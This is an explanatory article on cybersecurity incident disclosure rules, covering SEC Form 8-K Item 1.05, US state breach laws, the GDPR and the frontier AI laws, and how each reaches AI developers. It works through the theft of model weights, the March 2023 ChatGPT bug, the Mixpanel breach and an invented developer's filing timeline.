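# Corporate cybersecurity incident disclosure rules and how far they reach AI developers

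## Who must be told when a company is hacked

Cybersecurity incident disclosure rules require a company to tell someone outside it when intruders break into its computer systems. The United States has no single disclosure law. Securities regulators, the fifty states and many other federal agencies have each written their own rules. The European Union has several more, and since 2024 the EU, California and New York have added duties meant for developers of advanced AI. One break-in can trigger several of these laws at once, but even the theft of something very valuable may trigger none.

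Who must be told about a hack depends mostly on what kind of company was hacked and what the intruders took. Both criteria are awkward to apply to AI developers such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Only some of these companies sell shares on a stock exchange, and their most valuable asset, the trained model, is a file of numbers that contains no customer records.

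### Investors, affected people and government

Investors who own or may buy a company's shares care about a hack to the extent that it changes what the company is worth. Since 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, has required companies to disclose serious incidents. In the press release announcing the rule, Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, said that losing millions of files, like losing a factory in a fire, may matter to investors (SEC, 2023). Investors therefore get a business account of the hack, covering what happened, how far it reached, and what it has cost or will probably cost.

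The threshold for disclosure is *materiality*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider the information important. This threshold varies by company, so a theft that would bankrupt a small firm may be immaterial to one worth a trillion dollars, even if it matters a great deal to people who own none of its shares.

People whose personal data the intruders exposed need to know which details got out, so that they can freeze their credit, change a password or watch a bank account. State breach laws exist to let consumers take such steps against identity theft, according to *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023), a study by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Lawyers call the company's notice to affected people a *breach notification*, and the company often has to send a copy to a state regulator too.

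Government bodies want reports for a wider mix of reasons: to help the victim, warn the next target, identify the attacker, and supervise the company. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps companies defend their networks, changed its incident form in November 2026. The new version should help analysts decide which reports to read first and notice when separate attacks may be linked, according to Pogorelec's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). It also collects details in the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Most of this information would not help investors or people whose passwords have been stolen.

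Columbia SIPA's *Comments on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023), which a university research group sent to the White House, recommends mandatory incident reporting on economic grounds for industries where outsiders know much less about the risks than the companies do. It contrasts nuclear power, where regulators know the plants' risks and operations very well, with water utilities, where few outsiders can see the dangers. AI developers look more like the water utilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of AI risks, some have publicly committed to protecting their models against criminal gangs and disloyal staff, while others have made no public security commitments.

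### Public companies and private labs

Here, a *public company* is one that must file reports with the SEC, usually because anyone can buy its shares on an exchange. Securities lawyers call it a registrant. A summary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' briefings, ties that term to the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A *private lab* is an AI developer with no such duty. Its investors, even very large ones, get the information they negotiated for, and nobody else has a right to see it.

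As of December 2026, most of the main US AI developers are public companies. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been public for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private but is expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

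The word "public" describes disclosures as well as companies. A *public disclosure* is information that anyone can read, such as an SEC filing. A *confidential report* goes to a government body that does not publish it. Public companies make both kinds. Google, for example, may have to describe a hack in an SEC filing and send a fuller, confidential account to an agency. A private lab does not have to make the filing, but it must still write to users whose data it has lost, and it may have to make a confidential report as well.

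Confidential reporting helps keep details of unrepaired weaknesses from attackers, and it encourages companies to come forward. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which reviewed how government might learn about harm from AI, cites existing systems that accept anonymized or confidential reports to encourage reporting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants the sharing of threat information to stay voluntary as well as confidential. It argues that companies forced to share tend to share less, especially when the law gives them little protection from liability.

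The Chamber speaks for the companies that would carry the burden, and there is some evidence about what happens when reporting is left to them. Evans and Noro (2026), in *Defragmenting international cybersecurity regulations*, cite a British government survey in which roughly two-thirds of businesses that had suffered a breach told no outside body about it. (Many of those breaches were probably trivial, so the figure says less about serious attacks than it seems to.)

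Nobody outside the agency can learn from a confidential report. When the SEC proposed its rule, critics objected that public filings might harm national security and would duplicate the confidential reports that Congress had already ordered for critical infrastructure. The Atlantic Council replied in a comment to the SEC that making the information public was an advantage, because it would help the wider security community as well as investors.

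### What an AI developer has to lose

User data is the most familiar loss in a hack. People type medical worries, legal trouble and unfinished work into chatbots, and business customers connect whole archives of documents to them. Breach laws cover only the kinds of personal data each statute lists, so whether a company must notify someone about a stolen conversation depends on what that person wrote in it.

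*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them, often over months and at enormous cost, until the model performs well. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) explains that the weights deserve more protection than almost anything else a developer has, because they combine the results of the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. Whoever copies them can, in some cases, use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. Because the thief takes only a copy, the developer still has its own file, the service keeps running, and customers notice nothing.

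*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes two kinds of harm from such a theft. A rival could erase what may be years of technological lead, which would hurt both the developer and its country. The theft could also endanger everyone else, because a thief could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests and distribute the altered version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that a thief lacks developers' reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution.

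According to the same *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is some evidence that thefts have been rare, but it is weaker than the same finding would be for events as visible as train crashes. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time and had no duty to tell investors at large about a theft. Copying a file also causes no visible disruption, so a theft could have stayed unknown to the public, or even to the developer.

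Training methods are the know-how used to produce a model's weights, such as how to prepare the data, which experiments failed, and how to keep thousands of chips busy. An employee can carry much of this out in a folder. In 2024 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of a Chinese national living in California for theft of AI trade secrets from Google, a case that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists among its references. The announcement came from prosecutors, who decide for themselves when to make a case public.

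A breach of internal messages is the hardest kind to assess. An intruder who reads a company's email may find passwords, plans for unreleased products, frank discussion of safety problems, or nothing sensitive. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems among the known breaches at leading AI companies. After such a breach, the company has to work out what the messages contained before it can say whom it must tell.

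### What a report is for

Lawmakers mostly have not based reporting rules on what each audience needs, as Jason Healey complains in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026). Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, quotes the federal government's own count of 13 separate forms and 10 websites for reporting incidents. Of the 22 federal agencies that require reports of cyber incidents, only three accept a form designed by another agency. The count excludes state and foreign governments.

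Healey argues that efforts to merge these demands will keep failing until governments know why they want each report. An agency should start with the decision or action the information is supposed to drive. That purpose determines how soon the report must arrive and which questions belong on the form.

*Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations* (Healey and Dab, 2024) gives examples of how soon agencies need incident reports. When a Russian ransomware group disrupted Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast, the Department of Homeland Security needed to know immediately to judge the effect on public safety and other infrastructure. An agency that wants to learn which security controls work, or to compile statistics for insurers, can gather the information over weeks and months. Yet Congress set a single 72-hour deadline for critical infrastructure reports that serve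 both kinds of purpose. As a result, a security team in the middle of an emergency will likely spend time answering questions that could wait.

The same article suggests that clear purposes would not be enough. All the states write breach laws for the same broad reason, to protect their residents' data, but they disagree on details. New Jersey requires a company to notify the state police before it notifies consumers, while Virginia requires it to notify the attorney general and consumers at the same time. The SEC took its deadline from its existing practice for other material events. Healey and Dab list eight causes of disharmony, only one of which is unclear or competing purposes. Healey's test is therefore more useful for judging a rule than for getting fifty legislatures to agree.

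This test also works well for AI. A thief can start running stolen model weights as soon as the copy is complete, so a government that hopes to trace the copy or warn likely victims needs a confidential, technically detailed report within hours. Shareholders need an estimate of the commercial damage, which takes longer to make and should reach them all at the same time, so no single document can serve both them and the government well.

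### The families of rules

The laws that can reach an AI developer fall into five groups. The European entry in the table combines several laws because, as Evans and Noro point out, one incident there may require reports under NIS2 (a directive on the security of important services), the Cyber Resilience Act (on digital products) and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), each with its own definitions and thresholds. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) dates from 2022, but the rule to implement it was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

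| Family of rules | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Public companies | An incident that the company judges material | Investors, through an SEC filing | Yes |
| US state breach laws | Businesses that hold residents' personal data, public or private | Exposure of the kinds of data that the statute lists | Affected people, often a state regulator too | Sometimes; some states post the notices |
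| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Companies in critical infrastructure sectors | A substantial cyber incident | CISA | No |
| EU security and data protection law | Important services, makers of digital products, holders of personal data | Serious incidents, exploited flaws, personal data breaches | Authorities; affected people in grave cases | Mostly no |
| Frontier AI laws (California, New York, EU) | Developers of the most capable models | A "critical safety incident" (the states) or "serious incident" (EU) | State or EU authorities | Mostly no |

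In California, the last row covers only some thefts of frontier models. The state's SB 53 counts unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, and New York has adopted the same definition, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

If intruders copied a leading model's weights but accessed no user data and, as far as anyone knew, had not yet hurt anybody, state breach laws would not require the developer to notify anyone. CIRCIA has no rule in effect, and the theft would not yet meet California's definition. Anthropic would have to decide whether the theft was material to its investors, and it is hard to see how it would not be, since the model is the company's main product. None of the US laws in the table would require OpenAI to tell anyone. If the intruders had instead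 taken a file of users' names and Social Security numbers, both companies would have to notify those users.

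## Notice to people whose data were taken, from 2002

The California Legislature passed the first breach notification law in the United States, *SB 1386* (2002). The governor approved it on September 25, 2002, and from July 1, 2003 any business or state agency that lost certain personal data to an intruder had to tell the Californians affected. The law responded to concern about identity theft, which takes little more than a name and a Social Security number. Skinner, in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, lists thefts from the months before the law took effect, including those of the records of 55,000 students and faculty at the University of Texas and eight million credit card numbers from a data processing center in Nebraska.

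Some businesses opposed the bill. *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002), a letter to the bill's author from the Investment Company Institute, which represents the mutual fund industry, called the bill vague and overbroad and predicted that it would not reduce or prevent identity theft. The prediction has some merit, since a notice arrives after the data are taken and helps only people who act on it.

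California's law spread to other states because its coverage depended on where the victim lived. It applied wherever the company was based and wherever the break-in happened, according to FindLaw's *Disclosure of Security Breaches Required by New California Privacy Legislation*, so a national company had to write to its Californian customers but not to those in other states. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold personal records to criminals, first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, then to more than 100,000 people elsewhere after other states' attorneys general complained. Many legislatures passed their own versions within two years, and Alabama and South Dakota were the last to do so, in 2018.

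Congress never replaced this patchwork of state laws with a general federal law, and some consumer advocates were glad. In 2009 EPIC, a privacy group, testified against a national law that would override them, citing the protections states had invented, according to its *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011).

### What California requires now

The rule for businesses is in section 1798.82 of the California Civil Code. It covers anyone who does business in the state and owns or licenses computerized data that includes personal information. It applies to private labs on the same terms as public companies.

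*Personal information* has a narrow meaning here, and a name and email address alone do not qualify. The 2002 version covered a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a financial account number with any code needed to use it. The legislature has since added medical and health insurance information, passport numbers, and biometric and genetic data, among other things. Since 2014 the definition has also included a username or email address together with the password to an online account, even if no name is attached.

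The theft of login details is therefore the most obvious way for a chatbot company to trigger the law. It is harder to tell which stolen conversations are covered. Medical information includes facts about someone's mental or physical condition, so a chat in which a named user describes depression may count, while one about a divorce probably does not. After a large theft, the developer might have to search the stolen conversations to find out whom it must notify.

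A company must give notice when an unauthorized person has acquired the data, or when it reasonably believes one has. The law has no harm threshold, according to DWT's *California*, a law firm's summary, so the company must give notice even if the thief will probably do nothing with the data. It does not have to if the data were encrypted and the intruder did not also get the key, which gives companies a good reason to encrypt.

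The original law did not specify what a notice had to contain. A 2011 amendment set required contents, including instructions for contacting credit agencies. It also required companies, from 2012, to notify the state attorney general whenever they notify more than 500 Californians about one breach, according to Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements*. The company sends a sample of the letter, with personal details removed. The attorney general's office posts these samples online, which makes the letter to customers a public disclosure, though usually a brief one.

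For more than twenty years the law set no deadline. Companies had to give notice without unreasonable delay, and they disagreed about what was reasonable. *AB 1035* (2019), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a bill that would have set a 45-day limit, cites Google, which learned in March 2018 of a breach affecting half a million accounts and disclosed it in October.

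SB 446, signed in October 2025, introduced a deadline. Since January 1, 2026, companies have had 30 calendar days from discovering a breach to notify the people affected, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement* (2025). If the breach happens at a supplier holding another company's data, the supplier must tell the data's owner, whose 30 days start then. A company may take longer if police need the delay or if it has to work out the scope of the breach and restore its systems. It must send the attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying consumers, so a company that meets both deadlines may tell the state as late as 45 days after discovering the breach.

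Customers injured by a violation of SB 1386 can sue. Before the law took effect, the law firm Littler warned employers that such suits might become class actions. It thought it was unclear whether employees who were not customers could also sue.

New York's law is similar but stricter in several places. California requires notice when data are acquired, while New York also requires it when data are only accessed, such as when an intruder has read files and left no sign of copying them. New York companies must also notify state authorities no matter how few residents are involved. Both states now allow 30 days, but in 2024 New York removed the extra time for determining a breach's scope and restoring systems, according to Fisher Phillips' *California likely to soon require data breach notifications*. The firm saw signs that SB 446's author would do the same in California, but the final law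 kept the extra time.

A company with customers in every state has to check all fifty statutes. In practice, many write to everyone at about the same time.

### The European test

The EU's GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, defines personal data much more broadly, as any information relating to an identifiable person. A name, an email address or a chat about a divorce all qualify. A breach can also occur without an attacker, for example when an accident shows one customer's data to another.

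Once there has been a breach, the company applies two tests of risk. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection regulator, sets them out:

- Under Article 33, the company must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It is excused only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A late report must explain the delay.
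- Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high.

(In 2025 the European Commission proposed a longer deadline and a higher threshold for the report to the regulator.)

Under the European rules, a company must tell the regulator first, within days, and must tell the people affected only about the more dangerous breaches, so the regulator is often the only one told. California's law puts notice to the people affected first, and a company must send a letter to any Californian whose Social Security number has leaked, regardless of how it judges the risk.

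The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if the services are free. OpenAI argued that it had launched ChatGPT as a research preview and that the regulation applied only once Europeans had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. The Italian regulator rejected this argument because OpenAI had chosen to put a free, easy-to-use service online for the whole world.

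A company with no base in the EU has to deal with the regulator in every member state where it operates. Once it has a main office in one member state, the *one-stop-shop* rule makes that country's regulator the lead on cross-border cases. OpenAI's lead regulator is the Irish Data Protection Commission, and a court later decided a case based on the date it took over that role.

### Weights, source code and research messages

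If intruders copied only a model's weights, whether California requires notice depends on whether that file includes anyone's name together with a listed item such as a Social Security number. On its face, it does not. OpenAI told the Italian regulator that ChatGPT does not rest on a database and that personal data should be considered dematerialized once the company has converted it into tokens, the fragments of text on which a model trains.

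Models memorize some of their training text, and researchers have got them to reproduce names and contact details. OpenAI told the regulator that it could not exclude personal information from training in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works. A lawyer could argue that weights "include" a name and a Social Security number if someone can extract both from them. This argument seems unlikely to succeed, and even if it did, the developer would have to send letters only to the few people whose details it could identify.

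The argument is stronger in Europe. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, took the view in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that this depends on how likely anyone is to extract the data. If a model were not anonymous, the theft of its weights could be a personal data breach, and the developer would have to consider reporting it within 72 hours. But the report would go to a privacy regulator and concern the risk to people in the training data, not whether the thief could remove the model's safeguards or had caught up with a rival.

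The source code for training a model is a trade secret, and breach laws do not protect trade secrets. A company whose code was stolen might still have to notify people if its programmers had left customer records in a test file, or usernames and passwords in the code.

Notice laws treat stolen research messages differently. A discussion of a failed experiment identifies the people who wrote it, but their names and opinions alone would not require notice under California law. The messages would also have to contain a listed item, such as a passport number someone pasted in for a visa application. Under the GDPR, the messages of staff at a European office are personal data, and the company would have to judge the risk to those employees when deciding whether to notify them. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages involved this kind of material.

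So the notification laws cover the developer's customers and, to some extent, its staff. They cover its technology only when a file containing it also includes somebody's personal details.

### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own history. The cause was a bug rather than a hack, and OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces it to an open-source program that the company used to fetch user information from temporary storage.

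The program kept a pool of shared connections. It sent each request and received the reply on the same connection, which then became available to somebody else. If a request was canceled at the wrong moment, its reply could stay behind, and the next person to use that connection might receive it. Usually the mismatch just caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the type the second request expected, the system displayed it. At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in canceled requests, which gave each connection a small chance of returning the wrong data.

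OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and fixed the bug. It then found that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who had been active during a nine-hour window. Other users could have seen these subscribers' names, email and payment addresses, and the type, last four digits and expiration date of their credit cards. The bug did not expose full card numbers.

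That probably did not trigger California's law. The last four digits are not a card number, and neither a chat title nor a billing address is on the law's list. The GDPR clearly applied, however, and OpenAI reported the bug to the Irish regulator on March 23, within the 72-hour limit, with a count of potentially affected users in each EU country. The next day it emailed the users and published its explanation. OpenAI maintained that the risk was not high and that it had told users voluntarily.

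OpenAI reported the incident to the Irish regulator and assumed it would pass the information on, because OpenAI was about to set up an Irish subsidiary. But the subsidiary did not exist until March 24. The Italian regulator, which had opened its investigation after reading press reports, concluded that the one-stop-shop rule could not apply to a company with no European base. OpenAI should have notified the regulator in every country where users were affected, including Italy, which had 440 of them.

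Earlier, the regulator had also treated OpenAI's emails to users as an admission that the risk was high. It did not repeat this in its finding. That was for the better, because a company that expects its emails to be treated as admissions has a reason to tell its users as little as possible.

The Italian regulator, the Garante, soon widened its investigation far beyond the bug. On March 30, 2023 it temporarily restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, citing among other things the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for training on personal data. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. Only €320,000 of that, about 0.03% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue, was for failing to report the breach. The Garante rated the failure to report the breach as minor because few Italians were affected, the data were ordinary, and OpenAI had fixed the problem quickly and had at least told a regulator.

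The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. The Irish regulator had formally recognized OpenAI's Irish office on February 15, 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that from then on only the Irish regulator could take the final decision, and that the Italian regulator should have handed over the file. The Italian regulator had argued that it could still rule on violations that were already complete by that date, such as the missed report. The court replied that competence cannot depend on the type of violation, because a judge would then have to examine the merits before knowing which authority should have heard the case.

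The judgment settles who could punish OpenAI in November 2024. It leaves open whether OpenAI broke Article 33 in March 2023, which the Irish regulator will presumably deal with, according to a law firm's analysis, ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). An AI developer with no EU office would be unwise to read the judgment as permission to report to one regulator of its choice because, ADVANT Nctm warns, any national regulator may act against such a company until it has a recognized base.

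The public learned about the bug from users' complaints and then from OpenAI's post. The post explained the cause in unusual detail but gave only a percentage of subscribers, not a total. The figure of 440 Italians appeared in the regulator's decision, published in December 2024, 21 months after the event. The decision also made public the dates of the reports to Ireland and the time, 7:50 a.m., when a user first alerted the company. The regulator later removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), though copies survive elsewhere.

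### The Mixpanel incident of November 2025

The second case began at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI hired to record how people used the website where developers manage their access to its models. Intruders got into some of Mixpanel's systems by sending deceptive text messages, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). They then exported a file of customer data.

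According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware of an intruder on November 9, told OpenAI that it was investigating, and gave it a copy of the affected data on November 25. OpenAI published its notice the next day and began writing to the people affected. The data contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, account identifiers, and browser and operating system details, but no chats, passwords or payment details.

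Almost none of that is on California's list. A name with an email address and a rough location does not trigger section 1798.82, so state law probably did not require OpenAI to write to anyone. The 30-day limit was not yet in force either. If the same thing happened now with data on the list, OpenAI's 30 days would start when Mixpanel notified it, however long Mixpanel had already spent investigating.

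The GDPR fits better because it covers all of this as personal data if it concerns people in Europe. A supplier must tell its customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer then has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to notify the regulator. If OpenAI first became aware of a breach of its users' data on November 25, it had until November 28. If Mixpanel's earlier warning was specific enough to make OpenAI aware of the breach, the deadline came sooner. OpenAI's notice does not date that warning or mention a regulator.

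OpenAI did not have to tell European users unless the risk to them was high. It warned them that criminals might use the data for phishing, in which messages imitate a trusted sender. That danger is real but common after leaks of this kind. In its notice, OpenAI cited no legal duty and described the disclosure as a matter of transparency. Some business customers may also have had a contractual right to be told.

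The public learned the supplier's name, the main dates and the types of data within a day of OpenAI receiving the file. The first version of the notice mentioned only users of the developer service. On December 19 OpenAI added that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, and said it had notified them too. The notice never included the total number of people affected. A report to a regulator under Article 33 must include an approximate number where possible, but regulators do not normally publish those reports.

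## The SEC turns guidance into a rule, 2011 to 2023

While the states were passing breach notification laws, federal securities law had no rule about hacking. Public companies had to tell investors what was material, and each decided for itself whether a hack was material. According to JD Supra, five senators asked the SEC for guidance in 2011, and its staff issued some that October, apparently in response.

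SEC staff acknowledged in *CF Disclosure Guidance* (2011) that no disclosure requirement mentioned cyber incidents, but they listed several that could cover them. If thieves took important intellectual property, for example, the company should use the part of its regular reports where managers discuss results to describe what was stolen and how the loss would affect its finances. A company that had already suffered a serious attack should not describe attacks as only a possibility. The staff also assured companies that they never had to publish a "roadmap" for intruders. The guidance was advice, and the commissioners who run the SEC had neither approved nor disapproved it.

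In February 2018, the commissioners issued their own cybersecurity guidance for the first time, according to Hunton's *SEC Publishes New Guidance on Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosures*. Alston & Bird's *SEC Adopts Statement and Interpretive Guidance on Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2018) notes that the vote was unanimous. But Hunton says an agency cannot make new law through guidance, because a new rule requires public notice and comment.

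The SEC (2018) therefore mostly restated existing duties. It warned executives not to trade their company's shares between discovering an incident and disclosing it. It also encouraged companies to report material incidents promptly on Form 8-K, which public companies use for important events that cannot wait for the next quarterly or annual report. The form had no item for hacks, so companies often used Item 8.01, an optional heading for other events. (Stock exchanges had their own rules. Nasdaq, for example, required listed companies to disclose promptly any material information likely to affect their share price.)

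### Why the SEC found guidance inadequate

Companies started to write about hacking in their annual reports. According to a survey that the SEC cited in 2018, about 88% of the public companies in the Fortune 500 listed cybersecurity as a risk in reports filed in 2012. But investors could not learn from a warning about possible attacks whether a company had already been hacked.

The SEC (2023) described the remaining problems with incident disclosure in its adopting release, the document that published and defended the new rule. Some companies reported incidents on Form 8-K and others in an annual report, a press release or on their website, and some never said whether the incident was material. In 2021, companies took an average of 80 days to disclose a breach after discovering it, according to the data firm Audit Analytics. SEC staff also found incidents that were reported in the press but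 not in the victims' filings. Of 71,505 Form 8-K filings in 2022, only 35 reported a material cybersecurity incident.

These figures are good evidence that disclosure was slow and uneven, but weaker evidence that companies were hiding material incidents, since most breaches are small. One critic cited a study that found that fewer than 1% of breaches were material. The SEC admitted that it did not know which undisclosed incidents a rule would lead companies to disclose.

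The SEC gave a plausible explanation for why companies would keep quiet about attacks. Managers dislike releasing news that will lower the share price, and they have little reason to consider how disclosure benefits people outside the company. One study cited in the SEC's release found that shares fell by an average of 0.84% relative to similar companies in the three days after an attack became public, or about $495 million per attack. Until the news comes out, people who buy the shares pay too much, and insiders or the hackers themselves can profit by selling first.

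The SEC proposed a rule in March 2022 and received more than 150 comment letters. It adopted a narrower version on July 26, 2023 by three votes to two, according to Mintz's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Rules for Public Companies* (2023). The rule's two main parts are Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which requires public companies to report material cybersecurity incidents, and Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which requires them to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk. Most companies had to comply with Item 1.05 from December 18, 2023, and smaller ones from June 15, 2024. The 2018 guidance still applies to matters the rule does not cover.

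### What counts as an incident

A *cybersecurity incident* is an unauthorized occurrence, on or through a company's information systems, that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or any information in them. A series of related occurrences can count as one incident. An intruder who copied a model's weights in small pieces over several months would therefore cause one incident, and the company could not avoid reporting it by judging each piece separately.

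The definition does not require an attacker. The SEC generally considers accidents unauthorized and gives the example of a company that exposes customer data by mistake. If OpenAI had been a public company in March 2023, the bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's chat titles would have been a cybersecurity incident, and OpenAI would have had to consider whether it was material.

The definition also covers both outsiders and staff, so an engineer who copies secret training code without permission causes an incident just as a foreign spy does. But it covers only electronic information systems, so the theft of a paper notebook would not count, whatever it contained.

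The rule also covers systems that a company uses but does not own. Many companies asked the SEC to cover only systems they owned or controlled, but it kept the words "owned or used", reasoning that a company could otherwise escape the rule by contracting out all its computing. AI developers often train and store models on rented cloud servers. If intruders stole a model from a cloud provider, the developer, the provider, both or neither might have to file, depending on what the theft meant for each one's investors. The developer would have to disclose what it knew, but it would not generally have to question the provider beyond their usual channels of communication.

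### When an incident is material

Item 1.05 uses the ordinary legal test of materiality, which comes from two Supreme Court cases. *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) concerned a document that asked shareholders to approve a sale of their company's assets and allegedly left out facts about the buyer's influence over the company. A lower court had held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. In other words, the shareholder would have seen the missing fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

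*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) addressed when events that may never happen are material. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued. Basic argued that talks were immaterial until the two companies had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected any such fixed point and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing the probability that it will occur against its magnitude for the company.

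The same weighing applies to the consequences of a hack, which are uncertain even though the break-in has already happened. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion loses a copy of its best model. It is 95% likely to spend $40 million on investigation and repairs, an expected cost of $38 million, or less than 0.1% of its value. There is also a 10% chance that a rival will use the copy to take business worth $15 billion, an expected loss of $1.5 billion, or 3% of its value, so the less likely outcome is the one that matters to investors. Courts do not require this calculation, and nobody could estimate the 10% with much confidence, but the example shows why a company cannot dismiss a serious harm just because it is unlikely.

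Several commenters wanted a numerical trigger, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because some harm is hard to quantify, including damage to a company's reputation, competitiveness or customer relationships. A company may also have to report an incident before it has suffered any harm. The SEC's example is a theft of intellectual property in which the company can foresee losses as the thief sells what was stolen. A theft of model weights would closely resemble this example.

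The SEC also told companies to resolve doubts in favor of investors, quoting *TSC*, but in the same opinion the Supreme Court warned against flooding shareholders with information. Neither case helps much with harm to people who are not investors. The theft of a model that helped criminals attack hospitals would be material if lawsuits, regulation or lost customers would hurt the developer enough, but not because of the danger to the hospitals alone.

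### Four business days from the decision

A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material. The period does not run from the break-in or its discovery. Four business days had been the standard Form 8-K deadline since 2004.

To stop companies from putting off the decision about whether an incident is material, the rule requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. The proposal had said "as soon as reasonably practicable", which critics thought would force premature judgments. A board, a committee or one or more officers can decide. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a committee's meeting past the time it normally takes to convene and rewriting internal procedures to allow more time. A company also cannot wait until its investigation is complete. If intruders have reached its "crown jewels", meaning the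 data it could hardly operate without, it may know enough to decide while much is still unclear.

The following timeline is for Halden, an invented AI developer whose shares trade on Nasdaq.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What Item 1.05 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, February 3 | An intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen password | Nothing yet, since Halden does not know |
| Monday, March 16 | Security staff discover the intrusion | Halden must assess materiality without unreasonable delay |
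| Thursday, March 19 | Investigators confirm that the intruder copied the weights of Halden's main model | Halden probably knows enough to decide |
| Tuesday, March 24 | A committee of executives decides that the theft is material | The four business days start on Wednesday |
| Monday, March 30 | Halden files Form 8-K, stating that it cannot yet estimate the lost revenue | This is the last day to file |
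| Wednesday, April 22 | Halden completes its estimate | Another four business days start on Thursday |
| Tuesday, April 28 | Halden files an amendment with the estimate | This is the last day to amend |

Investors learn of the theft 11 days after Halden confirms it and 55 days after the break-in. The gap between March 19 and March 24 is the weakest part of Halden's position, and the company would have to justify it if the SEC asked. If the committee had really needed until April 14, the filing would have been due on April 20. If the intruder had also taken users' Social Security numbers, Halden would have had to write to the affected Californians by April 15, because the state's 30-day deadline runs from discovery.

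Halden could have warned other developers or the government on March 16. The SEC says that sharing information about a threat does not necessarily mean the company has judged the incident material, as long as the sharing does not delay that decision.

A company may also disclose an incident before it has decided whether the incident is material, or after deciding that it is not. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024), then head of the SEC division that oversees company filings, encouraged companies to use a different item of Form 8-K for these disclosures, such as 8.01.

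### What the filing must contain

The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material or reasonably likely material impact on the company, including on its finances. The SEC's proposal would also have required the company to disclose when it discovered the incident, whether the incident was ongoing, whether anyone had stolen or altered data, and whether the company had fixed the problem. Critics objected that such details would help attackers, and the SEC dropped them as separate requirements.

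Item 1.05 therefore does not specifically require a company to state whether intruders took its model weights. Halden would still find it hard to leave that out, because its committee found the incident material because of the copied weights. If an attack were material because of a long service outage instead, a developer might reasonably say little about some stolen research code.

The company may omit specific or technical information about its planned response, its security systems or possible weaknesses if the detail would impede its response or repairs. Halden could leave out which account the intruder used and how the weights left the network, but it could not use this exception to hide that an incident had happened.

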